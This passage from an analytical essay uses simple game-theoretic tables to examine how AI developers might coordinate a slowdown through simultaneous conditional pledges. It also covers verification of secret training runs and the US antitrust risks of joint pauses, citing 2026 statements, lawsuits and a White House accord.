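An additional willing company has the opposite effect in the wide-gap list. Suppose the company that otherwise never adopts commits for its own reasons. Adoption then stops at two without the company that has threshold 3 but reaches all eight with it, so that company brings in five others. Another willing company therefore makes an early adopter less important where one was enough to bring in the rest, and more important where two are needed. A developer that hears a rival is about to commit can't tell from that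 alone whether its own commitment has become redundant or decisive.

### Pledges that take effect together

Now suppose there are five developers, each with a threshold of 3 and the same payoffs as before. A developer that holds back alone gets −3, so none does, even though each would get 1 instead of 0 if all five held back.

| Companies that commit unconditionally | Final number of adopters |
|---|---|
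| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 |

An unconditional commitment achieves nothing here until two other companies have made one. One company has to accept a loss of 3 and another a loss of 2, each hoping that a third will commit.

A conditional pledge lets a company commit to restraint without the risk of restraining alone. Suppose each of five companies promises to hold back if the other four do. If the condition is that the other four are already holding back, each company waits for the others to act, and all five can keep racing without breaking their word. The condition has to be that the other four have signed, and all the pledges have to take effect on the same day. A company then loses nothing by signing early, because its pledge isn't in force until the others have signed.

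The ozone treaty's entry rule worked this way. Anyone designing such a rule must choose how many signatures to require. If five companies would each prefer to join once three others had, four signatures would be enough, because each signatory would have three others. The fifth company would then see four adopters and prefer to join too. Requiring all five signatures would let any one company block the agreement. If each company independently has the same chance of signing, the odds are as follows.

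| Chance that each company signs | Chance that all five sign | Chance that at least four sign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 92% |
| 70% | 17% | 53% |
| 50% | 3% | 19% |

The lower requirement looks much better, but that depends on the penalty for staying out. Without the penalty, the four companies that restrain get 0 each while the outsider gets 4, so every company would like to be the outsider. Requiring all five to sign makes every company pivotal, since one that refuses gets 0, because nobody restrains, and one that signs gets 1.

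A minimum membership rule of the kind Barrett studies can therefore sustain restraint even where there is no tipping point, but only if the other companies would really abandon the agreement when one refuses to join. With five companies, the other four might well abandon it, since they would get 0 each by going ahead without the holdout. With eight, the other seven would get 3 each by going ahead, so the holdout could expect them to rewrite the rule. That would leave it with 7 instead of the 4 it would get by signing.

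The best number of signatures to require depends on whether companies outside an agreement suffer or profit when others hold back, and nobody has measured that for AI developers. With five companies, requiring four signatures is safer than requiring all five if outsiders suffer, but all five need to sign if outsiders profit.

### What the heads of AI companies have said

Several AI developers have come close to making conditional pledges in public. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis and Amodei whether they would welcome slower development. According to The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI*, Hassabis said it might be good "to have a slightly slower pace", and Amodei said he would prefer that.

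In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* came closer to a promise. The company wrote that if there were systems for checking compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. In July, Hassabis called for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks.

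These statements make it more likely that some developers have thresholds below "never", but a company that never expects its rivals to stop can say at almost no risk that it would stop if they did. Anthropic's sentence is the most specific, but it describes what the company expects of itself. It is also conditional on what others *do*, and if every developer set that condition, they could all wait for each other. The threshold is very high too, because Anthropic writes that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, so American companies could not meet it alone.

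That is awkward for Amodei's plan, which puts coordination among democracies before any agreement with China. China Daily, a state newspaper, wrote that a global framework "that excludes China is not quite global", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware. The newspaper has its own reasons to object, but on Anthropic's terms it is right that the count would be incomplete without China.

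In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months, with no count of how many labs were willing. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to each lab's lack of confidence that the others would follow. The state of the technology may also have been a reason. Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Both explanations may be true, but conditional pledges could have fixed only the problem Felstead describes.

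To turn the statements into such a set, the companies would need to agree on which developers count, how many signatures start the pause, what the signatories must stop doing and for how long. Anthropic says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Someone would also have to collect the signatures, and the Business Times commentary suggests that middle powers such as Singapore could help to coordinate. A neutral country might be a good place to hold the pledges in secret until enough have come in. With the pledges secret, a company that overstated its threshold would risk blocking an agreement it wanted.

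### Finding out whether the others have stopped

Companies can still be tempted to cheat on a pledge that takes effect when others sign. Suppose the same five companies, again without a penalty, agree to a 12-month pause. Each gets 1 a month by keeping its word, or 12 in all. A company that secretly carries on gets 4 a month until the others find out, after which everyone races and gets 0.

| Months before the others find out | What the cheater gets | What it would have got by waiting |
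|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 |

The pause holds only if inspectors can find a secret training run within three months. They have to be faster near the end, because a company with two months left gives up a payoff of only 2 by cheating. This is a reason to avoid a fixed end date, or to tie the end to a safety result.

Secret training runs could be hard to detect. Anthropic writes that they are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the computers and other inputs have many ordinary uses. A company that kept going while others paused could take the lead. Anthropic cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that verification is possible in principle, but says that such arrangements took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long. By contrast, it says that one lab could start an unconditional pause immediately, since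 this requires no verification, but that it would accomplish much less.

Embedded evaluators could help here, but so far METR has broader access to Anthropic than to OpenAI, so Anthropic's rivals can learn more about whether Anthropic is waiting than Anthropic can learn about them. A company with a conditional pledge needs evaluators inside the other companies.

### Joint restraint and antitrust law

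Under American law, the safest commitment for a developer is one it makes without an agreement with its competitors, but that kind is also the least likely to bring others along. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges weigh most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits to competition with the harms. A few kinds are illegal "per se", whatever the justification. These include agreements to limit output, and a pact to delay models looks a lot like one.

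Felstead tests this on the most developed proposal for a coordinated pause, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Work would resume when the developers had dealt with the danger and the models met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers bind themselves.

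| Version of the pause | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk | What a rival has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement | Nothing |
| Each company contracts separately with a shared auditor, who triggers pauses | More defensible, but one firm's failed test still restricts another firm's output | Pause when the auditor says so |
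| The companies sign a formal pausing agreement | High, possibly illegal per se | Pause, or break the agreement |

Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating would let a pause hold. Felstead observes that the same features would prove to a court that an agreement existed.

Companies could argue that their agreement protects the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court ruled against the society because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause with a clear trigger, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years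 of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, whom federal guidance does not bind.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on September 12, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their evidence includes the public replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis. According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs date the start of the alleged coordination to the employees' statement in July.

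The case looks weak as a description of what happened, because executives who praised an essay had not promised to delay anything, but it is still going on. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. Whatever its outcome, the case gives companies a reason to avoid public signals that create common knowledge and to describe every safety decision as their own. Proof that OpenAI did something because Anthropic had done it would show that Anthropic was pivotal, but it would also help the plaintiffs, so outsiders will probably see little of it.

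Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between labs or issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that they didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

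The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these remarks, compares sharing information about a model's vulnerabilities to sharing technical information about cyberattacks, which a 2014 policy statement reassured companies they could do. It places discussions about release dates, training investment or the pace of progress much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Each company may slow its own models, but a joint slowdown raises greater concerns.

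Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A letter would reduce the legal risk from the government but not from private plaintiffs, because courts may find the guidance persuasive but don't have to follow it.

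Whether cooperation between companies is legal depends partly on how they describe and arrange it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts an agreement to slow down collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. The second would be easier to defend in court, but it would leave each company as unsure as before about whether its rivals will wait, and a conditional pledge is meant to remove that uncertainty.

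A law requiring every developer to stop at a given capability would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Some campaigners have turned to the courts instead. In November, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. All four companies accused of agreeing to slow down are also defendants in this suit, so they now face claims that they slowed too much and that they did not slow enough. An order against all five defendants would impose a joint pause without pledges, though it would not bind a developer outside the court's reach.

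The White House accord is the arrangement that has got furthest. On December 3, its six signatories agreed on common dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. No company has to hire an auditor before its rivals do, so the dates serve the same purpose as pledges that take effect together. The dates cover auditors, board committees and controls, and none limits how fast a company may develop its next model.
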